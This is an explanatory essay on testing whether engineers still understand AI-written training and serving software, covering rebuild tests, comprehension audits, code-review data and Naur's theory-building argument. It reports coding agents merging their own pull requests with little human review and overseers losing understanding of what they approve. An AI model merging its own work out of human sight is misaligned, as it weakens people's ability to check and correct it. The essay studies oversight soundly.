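# Who should take a rebuild test of an AI training and serving stack: original authors, newcomers or outside engineers

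## What a rebuild test is and who could take it

In a rebuild test, people reconstruct all or part of a working technical system under set limits on help and materials. At an AI company, the organisers would remove part of the software that trains or runs the company's models and give a team of engineers a fixed time to build a working replacement without AI assistance. The aim is to learn whether humans still understand software that AI systems now largely write.

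Who takes the test matters as much as what they rebuild. The engineer who designed a component, a colleague who joined last month and a competent outside engineer might all fail the same task, but the company would learn something different from each failure.

### The two stacks

A stack is a set of programs that depend on one another. The training stack is the software and surrounding procedures that turn data and computing power into a trained model. A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Training the largest models is far too big a job for one chip, so the stack splits the work across thousands of chips, keeps them synchronised, feeds them data in the right order and regularly saves the state of the run so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work.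 Some of what is needed to keep a run going is habit and judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large training runs as tricky work that relies on heuristics and on-the-fly interventions. Such know-how is often tacit knowledge, which people have but nobody has written down.

The serving stack runs the trained model for users at the required speed and cost. It receives requests from many people at once, groups them to keep the chips busy, stores each conversation's intermediate results in memory to avoid repeating calculations, and moves traffic when a machine fails. A good engineer can write a small program that loads a model and gets correct answers from it, but that program would be far too slow and expensive for millions of users. Most of the understanding worth testing is in what the serving stack adds to such a program.

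Neither stack covers everything a lab does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The stacks belong mainly to "build" (code and datasets) and "run" (training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving). A team could do very well on a rebuild test and still have poor judgement about which research to pursue.

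A whole stack takes many people years to develop, so a realistic test would pick one component with a clear job. The organisers withhold that component, state what the replacement must do, and compare the replacement's behaviour with the original's. "Without AI help" rules out coding agents, chat assistants and AI code completion, but allows compilers, debuggers and ordinary search. It is less clear whether it rules out documentation that an AI system wrote before the test. It seems best to treat this like any other document, because the company also needs to know whether people can work from it.

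### Why the question arises now

The share of code that AI writes at the leading labs has risen sharply in under two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure of 80% for OpenAI from its president, Greg Brockman, and one of 75% for new code at Google from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues still gave a figure of 50% for Google.

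The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But quantity is the relevant measure for understanding, because each engineer now answers for about eight times as much code and has to find the time to read it.

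Research work is moving the same way. According to company figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, and more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the human can do this without understanding the work.

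OpenAI compares the running time of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) with the hours people work in its research organisation. Until June 2026 the agents' total was lower. By mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. But steering an agent to a working result takes a different kind of knowledge from building it oneself.

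Some staff say they have largely stopped reading code. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier but now have to ask another copy of the model to read it. At Anthropic, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks, "and I don't understand why". Some of these individual remarks come from a statement meant as a warning, and others from a company's own selection. They show that the loss happens, but not how common it is.

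Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. If automation reduces hands-on work, researchers could lose the "detailed, ground-level understanding of systems and codebases" that they need to spot errors. They would then keep approving changes while becoming less able to tell good ones from bad ones.

At Anthropic, Claude has done the sort of tedious repair from which engineers used to learn how their systems fail. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would normally have expected this to take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of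 errors in the interface that customers' programs use to reach the models. The supervising engineer thought a human would have needed four years.

Colleagues also learn less from one another than they used to. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, with no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by humans. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it surely is, but an Anthropic employee saw a loss too, calling each favour that people now ask of Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

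Chan and colleagues note that automation could also help oversight, because it could free researchers' time for it and because AI systems leave logs far more complete than any human's. They compare automation to the move from assembly, the instructions a processor executes directly, to higher-level languages. Programmers gave up detailed control but could write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. On that view, losing the skill of reading raw code is no cause for regret. The comparison seems weaker for coding agents, however, because a compiler applies fixed rules to a program that a person has fully specified, while an agent makes design decisions that its user never considered. Anthropic says that its engineers supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

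Experiments on learners give some support to the worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned without it. Learning one library is very different from maintaining a training stack for years, so the trials only suggest what may happen to experts.

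Bodkin and colleagues observe that no metric from Anthropic or OpenAI addresses what the companies' staff understand. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and where computing power goes. OpenAI reports experiments, agent use and success rates. The closest metric is how often people intervene in an agent's work, but a person may intervene because they understood the code or merely because the output looked wrong.

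Meanwhile the systems are changing faster, so what an engineer knew about a component last winter may describe software that no longer exists. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI.

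### Three kinds of team, five levels of access

The original authors are the people who designed a component, or who directed AI systems to build it and accepted the result. The second half of that definition matters a lot at a company where Claude writes four-fifths of the code. Bodkin and colleagues likewise hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results responsible for all of it, however much of it AI performed. A test of the original authors measures retained knowledge, meaning what they still know and can use.

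Newcomers are competent staff of the same organisation who had no part in building the component. Recent hires are the obvious candidates. Newcomers must be competent because, if an engineer could not have built any component of this kind, their failure is not evidence that the company's documents are poor. Newcomers test whether the documentation is transferable, meaning good enough for people who did not build the system to work from.

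An outside team consists of engineers who have never worked for the organisation or seen its internal material, which excludes former employees and most contractors. Their result is evidence about regenerable understanding, which is what capable people can work out again from public sources.

A team's access level, which is chosen separately, determines what it may consult. At the strictest level, members rely on memory alone. The next level adds published papers, textbooks and open-source code, and the one after that adds internal design notes, manuals, run logs and accounts of past failures. At the source code level, the team can also read the programs around the missing component, or perhaps an older version of it, but not the current version, because that would allow copying. The most generous level adds advice from the authors, who can quickly supply information that no document contains.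 If a team receives information that its access level was meant to exclude, the result suffers from contamination, which even a casual lunch with an author may be enough to cause.

| Team | Natural access level | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | Memory only | Retained knowledge: what do the builders still know and can use? |
| Newcomers | Internal documents | Transferable documentation: can others work from what the company has written down? |
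| Outside team | Public sources | Regenerable understanding: can capable people work it out again? |

Organisers can break these pairings, for instance by giving the authors their own documents. But if they change the people and the access level at the same time, they cannot tell which change caused a difference in the results.

### One broken loader

Suppose the component is a checkpoint loader. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run, and the loader reads it back so that the run can continue after a crash. The copy holds the model's weights and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. For many optimisers, that state includes running averages of recent adjustments to each weight. Suppose also that the company's saving code compresses these averages to save space and puts the scaling factors needed to recover them in a separate file.

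The loader breaks, and a team writes a new one that restores the weights correctly but ignores the scaling factors. Training resumes without an error message, but the model's prediction error jumps, and the run may take days to recover or may never recover.

If the original authors wrote this faulty loader, they either forgot how their own system saves its state or never knew. For example, an agent may have added the compression, and an engineer may have approved it because the tests passed. Either way, the people responsible will depend on AI to explain what happened the next time a real restart goes wrong.

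Newcomers working from the manual could make the same mistake simply because the manual never mentions the scaling factors, which the organisers can check. If the manual does explain them, the likely causes are the writing, the time limit or the newcomers themselves. If the authors passed the task that the newcomers failed, only a few people have the knowledge, and the company would lose it if they resigned.

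An outside team's failure to rebuild the loader means almost nothing, because no public source describes a private file format and even a skilled engineer couldn't guess it. Outsiders should instead be asked to write both the saving and the loading code, in any format, so that an interrupted run continues as if nothing had happened. Failure at that would be alarming, since open-source training software already does it. Success would show that the company could replace its loader if it had to, but not that anyone inside understands the current one.

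### Drills, and the missing full test

A related test, the AI-off drill, checks whether people can operate an existing system rather than rebuild it. In the proposed drill, a hospital or chemical plant would switch off its AI tools, and the staff would try to run the place safely for up to 72 hours with the remaining control screens, alarms and written procedures. Observers would time how long the staff take to regain stable manual control. The proposal's detailed example is an imagined exercise, and there are no results yet from a real plant. Engineers might keep a serving stack running through a long weekend without being able to rewrite any of it, and someone who could rewrite it might be unable to keep it running.

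No frontier lab appears to have published a full rebuild test of its training or serving stack, though a company may have run one privately. The closest published statement is narrower. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes further development at such a lab conditional on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. Even a test that a company announced might reach the public only in outline. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A detailed account of how to rebuild part of a training stack would be at least as sensitive.

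The evidence on who should take the test must therefore come from partial tests, proposals and other fields. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which question a component's authors without asking them to rebuild anything. Engineers outside the leading labs have built comparable training and serving systems for their own purposes. Some of the most complete cases involve older technologies. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, for example, a US weapons laboratory had young physicists try to design a nuclear bomb from public sources.

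## Questioning the original authors: comprehension audits at AI companies

A comprehension audit is an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research or engineering explain to independent auditors, without AI assistance, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. If they can't, the company has to stop building on it until they can. Bodkin and colleagues proposed the audit in October 2026 and compare it to a thesis defence. Their proposal appears to be the most detailed published plan for testing original authors at an AI company, and the organisers of a rebuild test could borrow much of the procedure.

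### How an audit runs

Auditors examine a "contribution", which might be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a change to the training recipe, a new dataset or a faster version of a system. It can include hundreds of code changes, or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Auditing whole contributions suits a company where agents write the code, because auditors would learn little about whether anyone understands the whole by asking about one small code change.

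Ideally the auditors are outsiders who work inside the company for months, with access to its source code, documents and training material. They go through much the same onboarding as a new engineer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, though neither commitment mentions testing what staff understand. The auditors follow the company's plans, code changes and use of computing power, and can run a fixed number of audits. They may pick a contribution because it is important or new, because they have not looked at that part of the company lately, or because there are signs that nobody read the code. They should also pick some at random so the company can compare results over time.

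The auditors then prepare without telling the contributors. They read the design documents, code, results and record of decisions, looking for signs of what people understood when they approved the work. AI may help the auditors find and learn the material, but they must know it well enough to run the meeting and defend their grade themselves. Any auditor who contributed to the work or supervised it must withdraw. If the auditors conclude from their preparation that people were properly engaged, or that the risk is low, they can skip the meeting and write a short report explaining why, but a contribution chosen in the random draw always gets a meeting.

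The contributors learn of the audit only when the auditors ask to meet them. Their organisation proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the history of the work. They can summon people who played a material part and disregard anyone who played none, which stops a company from sending its best explainer instead. The meeting must take place within a set period, too short for anyone to learn what they don't already understand. Bodkin and colleagues do not say how many days that is. A team that misses the deadline gets the result "Unable to Assess", and the contribution stays on hold until the meeting happens.

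The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers, and they must say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back in their own words and follow up. Any contributor may answer any question. Nobody on a large team can answer for everything, so the audit requires only that someone in the room can answer for each important aspect of the work.

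### What the contributors have to know

Contributors need a deep understanding of the architecture, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it, including the alternatives they rejected. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. Contributors do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally knows. The audit therefore covers only things that engineers used to understand as a matter of course, so the objection that nobody understands a large neural network does not apply.

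Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a five-person team has built a program that tries out many training configurations, scores each run and automatically passes the best checkpoint to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it. The team lead describes the design well and gives a good reason for ranking runs by a single combined score. The auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the program excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed could outrank runs that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team passes on architecture but fails on implementation, so it fails the audit.

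In the other case, an engineer saw a benchmark score swing by six points, ran the test again, got a normal result and shipped the report without finding the cause. This was poor science, because the engineer could not justify throwing out the first run. The team still passes, because the engineer could list the plausible causes and knew which question remained open. A rebuild test could not separate understanding from judgement as clearly, since bad judgement also produces a replacement that doesn't work.

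The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A team gets a conditional pass if the gap in its understanding concerns a non-critical part or arose because somebody left, and a manager then has a deadline for closing the gap. A single critical gap results in a failure. After a failure, the contributors must stop developing the contribution, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until they have shown that they understand it. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. The penalties apply to the organisation, and a bad result must not count against anyone in a performance review. A team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team cannot use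 an appeal to gain time to study.

The idea of setting a minimum level of understanding and enforcing it with unaided checks comes from an earlier paper, *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which defines a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least that a person in a given role must understand to oversee AI work rather than merely approve it. Someone above the threshold can check more than whether an output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to halt and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. Software engineers would need to know a system's assumptions, the conditions that must always hold in it and the ways it can fail. To check this, Lin and colleagues suggest having engineers, without assistance, diagnose a planted bug, trace the cause of a past incident, or explain the code's rationale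 and then extend it. The warning sign is an engineer who can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

Lin and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment and doesn't quantify the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues add a procedure and penalties but still leave the auditors to set the threshold. The threshold is also lower than a rebuild test's, because Lin and colleagues explicitly do not ask people to keep the full manual skill. An engineer could pass and still be unable to write the component. That may be fine if the company only wants its staff to supervise AI competently, but not if it wants to know whether they could work without it.

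### Who the author is when AI wrote the code

Auditors can decide whom to question by the rule that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it. Many developers already believe this. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, describes wide support for the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code", and some organisations have made it formal policy. But developers can take responsibility for code without knowing what is in it. Some reviewers in the same discussions felt that they were the first humans to look at what a colleague had submitted.

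*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that reviewers seldom know how each line of a change came about, so they guess at authorship and accountability from the change's description, tests and history, and from how the contributor answers questions. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents judging AI-written changes gave more weight to the expertise of the person who wrote the prompts than to the usual cues of authorship.

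An experiment at OpenAI is a hard test of the rule. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned writing code by hand. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines. AI agents had produced them through roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven did later. Humans could review the pull requests but did not have to. Agents reviewed one another's work and often merged their own. The resulting internal product was not part of a training or serving stack, but hundreds of people at the company used it.

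The engineers clearly directed this work by setting the priorities, writing the prompts and laying down the architecture. It is less clear whether they accepted it. If an agent merges its own change while the engineers are asleep, nobody has accepted that change in the ordinary sense. But Lopopolo says the humans validated outcomes, so they did accept how the product behaved. That probably counts as acceptance under the rule, which concerns the results of a whole contribution, not each line. Seven people would then be answerable for about 140,000 lines each.

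In an audit, the engineers would probably answer questions about architecture well, because the team had imposed a strict arrangement of layers and rules about which parts could depend on which. They would probably find questions about implementation harder, because they deliberately specified what had to hold and left the method to the agents. For instance, they required checks on incoming data, and the agents chose a library that nobody had specified. This is guesswork, since Lopopolo does not report what the engineers could explain unaided. Auditors would also find it harder to prepare, because agents wrote the documentation, the design history and many of the review comments, leaving little human writing from which to judge what the engineers understood.

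The rule still produces names in this case, but it identifies who is responsible rather than who knows the code. That is an advantage for a test, because if only people who had read the code counted as authors, a repository like this one might have hardly any, and the company would have nobody to examine. Lin and colleagues raise a fairness problem here. They argue that accountability should depend on control, so when a company arranges work in a way that people cannot follow, whoever arranged it is to blame. Bodkin and colleagues partly address this by making an executive responsible for the remedy after a failure.

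### What review activity shows

Code review used to more or less guarantee that a second person had read each change. To see whether this still holds, Bodkin and colleagues collected data on 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. The sample contains between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The researchers detected AI use from the traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the description of a change. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests carried such a trace. Many tools leave none, so this is a minimum for AI use. The researchers also separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, presumably with the help of automation.

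| Merged pull requests | Share reviewed by another human | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use, early 2024 | 77% | 4.0 |
| No detected AI use, June 2026 | 79% | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use, June 2026 | 71% | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | about 50% | 1.4–2.2 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 |

People still review most changes, but they leave less than half as many comments per line as before in the changes they review. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

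Two of the gaps in the table are weaker than they appear. The difference in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of pull requests. In repositories active throughout the study, the review rate for high-volume accounts fell only to about 40%, so much of the overall drop to 20% came from a changing mix of projects.

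The fall in comments per line holds up better, but it partly reflects much larger pull requests. For changes without detected AI use, multiplying the rates by the number of lines gives about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter.

Neither number measures understanding. A reviewer can read closely and have no comments, or leave ten comments about variable names. Colleagues may also discuss a change on a call, which this data would not show. In the fictional case of the crashed runs, a human or an agent had reviewed every pull request, and all the other process measures looked healthy too. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat review activity as a hint about where to audit. It is a weaker hint for the leading labs, whose private code may get more or less review than open-source code.

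### Why begin with the authors

If a training run breaks and the AI tools are unavailable or under suspicion, the company will call the people who built the component, so it would be relying on their knowledge. Their failure is also harder to explain away than that of newcomers or outsiders, because they cannot blame missing information. Their main remaining excuses are nerves and a language barrier, which auditors are supposed to allow for.

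Some experimental evidence suggests that authors have an advantage even when AI wrote much of the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small piece of code by hand and produce another with an AI chat assistant. The experimenters then planted errors in both, and in a third piece that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They took about 60 seconds per error in the AI-assisted code and 109 in the unfamiliar code. But each task involved a single short method, and participants looked for the errors in the same session, so the results are only weak evidence about a large system a year later.

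Authors who work with coding agents may have less of an advantage over strangers in understanding the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and made more accurate games, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Even those who approved the agent's changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average. These students had directed and accepted the work, so they meet the definition of an author. They were not professionals and had under an hour with the code, but the result is a reason to test authors rather than assume they understand their code.

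### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows that the people audited have the knowledge, but they can resign. Under a rule from Bodkin and colleagues, if a contributor has left, the auditors check the records to confirm that this person was responsible for the work. Anyone who keeps extending that work must then show, within a period the company set in advance according to the risk, that they understand it. The suggested period for important systems is two months, and in the meantime a gap caused by the departure can be given a conditional pass.

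They offer no evidence for the figure of two months, and it is hard to see what evidence they could have. The right period depends on the component and on what the departed person left behind. The rule also applies only when somebody is still adding to the work. A checkpoint loader that has run for three years without needing changes could remain in use after everyone who understood it has left, without triggering the requirement.

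Another difference is that the auditors try to establish what the contributors understood when they approved the work, while a rebuild test depends on what they still remember, which may be much less after a year.

An engineer can correctly describe how a loader restores the state of a training run and still spend a week failing to write one that works, because a conversation can skip details that a working program has to handle. Balepur and colleagues measured students' understanding of their code separately from their ability to extend it. After answering the comprehension questions, the students had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent users did about as well as the others, and perhaps slightly better, despite understanding their code much less, because the agent had left them a better program to start from. Students with better comprehension scores did extend their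 code more successfully, but comprehension and the quality of the starting code together explained at most about a third of the differences between students. A rebuild test takes the starting code away, so the original authors would have only their understanding to work with.

### Cramming, shallow audits and the missing pilot

Contributors might study hard in the days before the meeting, or get an AI system to coach them. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time to prepare and that contributors do not know the questions in advance. AI-generated answers do not count, and auditors who suspect cheating may fail the team. Bodkin and colleagues also say that a blameless process removes the motive, but this is not very convincing, since a failure can halt a release and the team's managers will care about that even if no individual suffers. Follow-up questions seem a better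 defence. The team with the crashed runs answered every question about the design well and ran into trouble only when the auditor asked to see the code.

Oertel and colleagues had the same problem in their experiment. They hid its real purpose until the participants had finished programming, because people who expected questions about their code would have studied it more than usual. A company cannot hide a standing programme of audits from its engineers, but some of their responses would be welcome. An engineer who reads the agents' code more carefully all year because an audit might come gains real understanding, which Bodkin and colleagues count as a second benefit of the scheme.

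An audit might also be too shallow to find anything. To prevent this, they propose using qualified auditors with deep access and enough time to prepare. But they concede that few independent organisations have the expertise, and that these rely on the labs' voluntary cooperation. An auditor who needs the lab's fees, or its permission to study its models, has a reason to be lenient. The strongest remedy they suggest is a legal requirement for external audits in which the lab does not choose its auditor.

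Nobody has yet piloted the method, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their own grading criteria as immature. They propose a trial of 22 audits at a frontier lab over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. Failures would not restrict development during the trial. The auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, aiming to agree at least 90% of the time. The trial could show whether the grades are consistent and how much time the audits take, but not whether the grades are right. If the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understand their work or the questions are too easy. One way to find out would be to ask a few of the teams that passed to rebuild part of what they had explained.

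## Newcomers with full documentation: Naur's compiler case

Original authors who can rebuild their component have shown that they know it, but not that they could pass on that knowledge in writing. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made an influential argument that they couldn't in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He described a team that received almost everything a newcomer could ask for and still misread the design.

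### Group A and group B

Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can execute, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a modestly extended version of the same language on a different computer. They decided to start from group A's compiler and signed a contract for support. Group A gave them the annotated program text, full documentation, a lot of further written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B therefore had far more information than the engineers who later had to remake Fogbank, a classified nuclear-weapons material, from incomplete records.

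Group B worked out how to fit the extensions into the compiler and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that were already part of the compiler's structure and were discussed at length in the documentation. It proposed patches instead, which would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that stayed entirely within the existing structure.

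Naur doesn't say what the facilities were, so this example is invented. Suppose one table in the compiler describes every kind of statement in the language, and all the later stages use it. An author would add the new statements as rows. A newcomer might read the chapter about the table, not realize that it was meant for this situation, and write a special case into each of five stages. Both versions would translate every test program correctly. The difference would matter only when somebody next changed the language and had to find all five special cases.

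With group A's corrections, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system for monitoring industrial production, which the producer adapted to each customer's sensors and displays. Each installation ran about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's installation and fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, since it was being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who looked after individual installations had documentation too,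 and the producer's staff had shown them how to use the system, but they still regularly got stuck. Usually they had misunderstood the documentation, and the producer's programmers could easily correct the misunderstanding.

In both of these cases, competent readers had the information but failed to see what it meant for the problem they were working on. A company can't fix that the way it can fix a manual that leaves something out.

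### What a program's "theory" is

Naur takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, knows that force equals mass times acceleration, and also sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets and can recognise other situations of the same kind. Naur thinks that nobody can reduce this recognition to rules, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face.

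On this view, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that no documentation can fully convey. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. They can also say why each part is the way it is. Those reasons may appeal to design rules, but deciding that a rule applies takes judgement. Finally, they can respond well to a request for a change, because they see which existing facility the new demand resembles. Group B lacked this last ability. A comprehension audit checks the explanations and the reasons, but it doesn't require anyone to change the program.

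### Reviving a program or starting afresh

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results for years. Its death shows when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory, which Naur calls "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. New programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher.

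Naur then softens the claim, calling revival costly at best and warning that the new team's theory may differ from the original and conflict with the program text in places. A new team, then, can seemingly form a theory of the program but can't be sure that it matches the original. This makes the strong claim hard to refute, because a defender could say that a successful team had merely formed a different theory. A company can test the weaker claim that newcomers working from documents will make changes that clash with the design.

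Naur advises discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. He thinks this is more likely to produce a viable program, at no higher and possibly lower cost, because working out a theory to fit somebody else's code is slow and frustrating. He gives no figures. The advice seems reasonable for a single component but much less so for a whole training stack.

Naur's terms don't fit well with code that AI agents wrote and no engineer ever understood. No human team ever had the program's theory, so in his sense it was never alive.

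### How far to trust two anecdotes

Naur experienced some of this himself and heard the rest from people directly involved. Neither case has a control group. Group A judged the proposals against its own design, which it may have overrated. Group B knew that experts would check its work, so it may have sent in rough ideas that it would have examined more carefully if working alone. Ten years of changes can ruin a structure even when some of the original authors stay. Naur says that similar problems are likely in a team that never breaks up but gradually replaces its members.

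Studies of open-source software cover many more projects. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, studied 36,464 projects on GitHub. About 90% had at some point lost all their core developers, meaning that none of them had contributed for at least a year. Of those projects, 27% later attracted a new core developer. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost their core developers and that 41% of those 315 had survived, usually thanks to a single newcomer. They also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over such projects. The main barriers they reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the repository, not difficulty understanding the code.

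This appears to count against "strictly impossible", but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey covered only people who had succeeded. Their main motive was their own use of the software, so they already knew something about it, and some may have been in touch with the original authors. Survival also only required somebody new to take on a large share of the work, so Group B's compiler would have counted as a survivor even after ten years of damage to its design. The projects that nobody revived don't support Naur either, since perhaps nobody wanted them.

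### Could the code or the prose carry the theory?

Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, quotes Naur's conclusion that documents are insufficient and replies, "We claim the opposite". Coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, so the theory of a program they work on has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. Anyone can also run the code to check whether that knowledge still holds, which isn't possible with knowledge in somebody's head.

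To support this, Monperrus analysed 29,260 session logs from his own coding agents. Edits that he could trace to something an agent had observed by running a program contained 28% of the lines that the agents wrote into lasting files. A newcomer with these logs could find out where an odd-looking number came from, which group B may not have been able to do. Monperrus also re-ran a sample of the agents' old queries. What the agent had learned still held in 72% of the 109 cases where the new result was informative.

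These results concern facts about files, tools and interfaces. They don't show whether an agent or a person who reads the code will extend it in keeping with its design. Agents need the theory to be in the code, but that doesn't prove it is there. Monperrus concedes that the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed and have to go into comments, which no machine checks. Even the part that a machine can check is often missing. Of 41 repositories written entirely by his agents, 33 had no tests.

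Naur never denied that someone could make working changes to an unfamiliar program with only text to go on, so the stronger argument against him, that agents do this every day, doesn't contradict his view. He wrote that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, but that only some of these fit the program's theory.

Another reply to Naur is to write the theory down in prose. In literate programming, which Donald Knuth proposed in 1984, the programmer writes an essay explaining the program and embeds the code in it. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, treats this as a rival school to Naur's and presents a language in which explanation, code and tests share a file. Burke recommends using the prose for what the code cannot express, such as the motivation for a feature or the constraints on a design. He admits that real programs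 do not routinely include well-structured explanations, and he leaves experiments to future work. Group B did have plenty of written design discussion, though nobody can now judge its quality.

Burke also saw his own coding agents make a mistake very like group B's. The language's keywords belonged in his project's grammar file, but the agents handled many of them in a separate layer of Python code until specific re-engineering moved them back. He noticed similar workarounds in other projects and says a human had to step in each time.

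### Experiments with newcomers

Recent experiments show that experts can pass on some of their knowledge by recording it. *LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Beko, a maker of home appliances. The program that sends Beko's payments to its banks dates from 2007 and has more than 30,000 lines. It had no documentation, and the only two engineers who knew it well had become managers. Five developers new to the program learned one feature from a guided tour of the code that an expert had prepared with AI help, and another from a tour made by AI alone. They scored 83% on quizzes after the expert's tours and 57% after the AI-only ones.

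However, the quizzes came with the expert's tours, so people who had taken those tours had probably seen the material the questions covered. When the second expert rated the developers' spoken explanations without knowing which tour they had taken, the gap was much smaller, at 79% to 76.8%. With only five participants, both comparisons are weak evidence.

Experts can even pass on something they never put into words. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded where experienced programmers looked while reading a codebase and showed this to novices in their code editor. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who saw the display went through the files in an order closer to the experts' and showed signs of needing less time and effort. Knowing where to look is part of what group B lacked, but a reader can open the right file and still not see why it matters.

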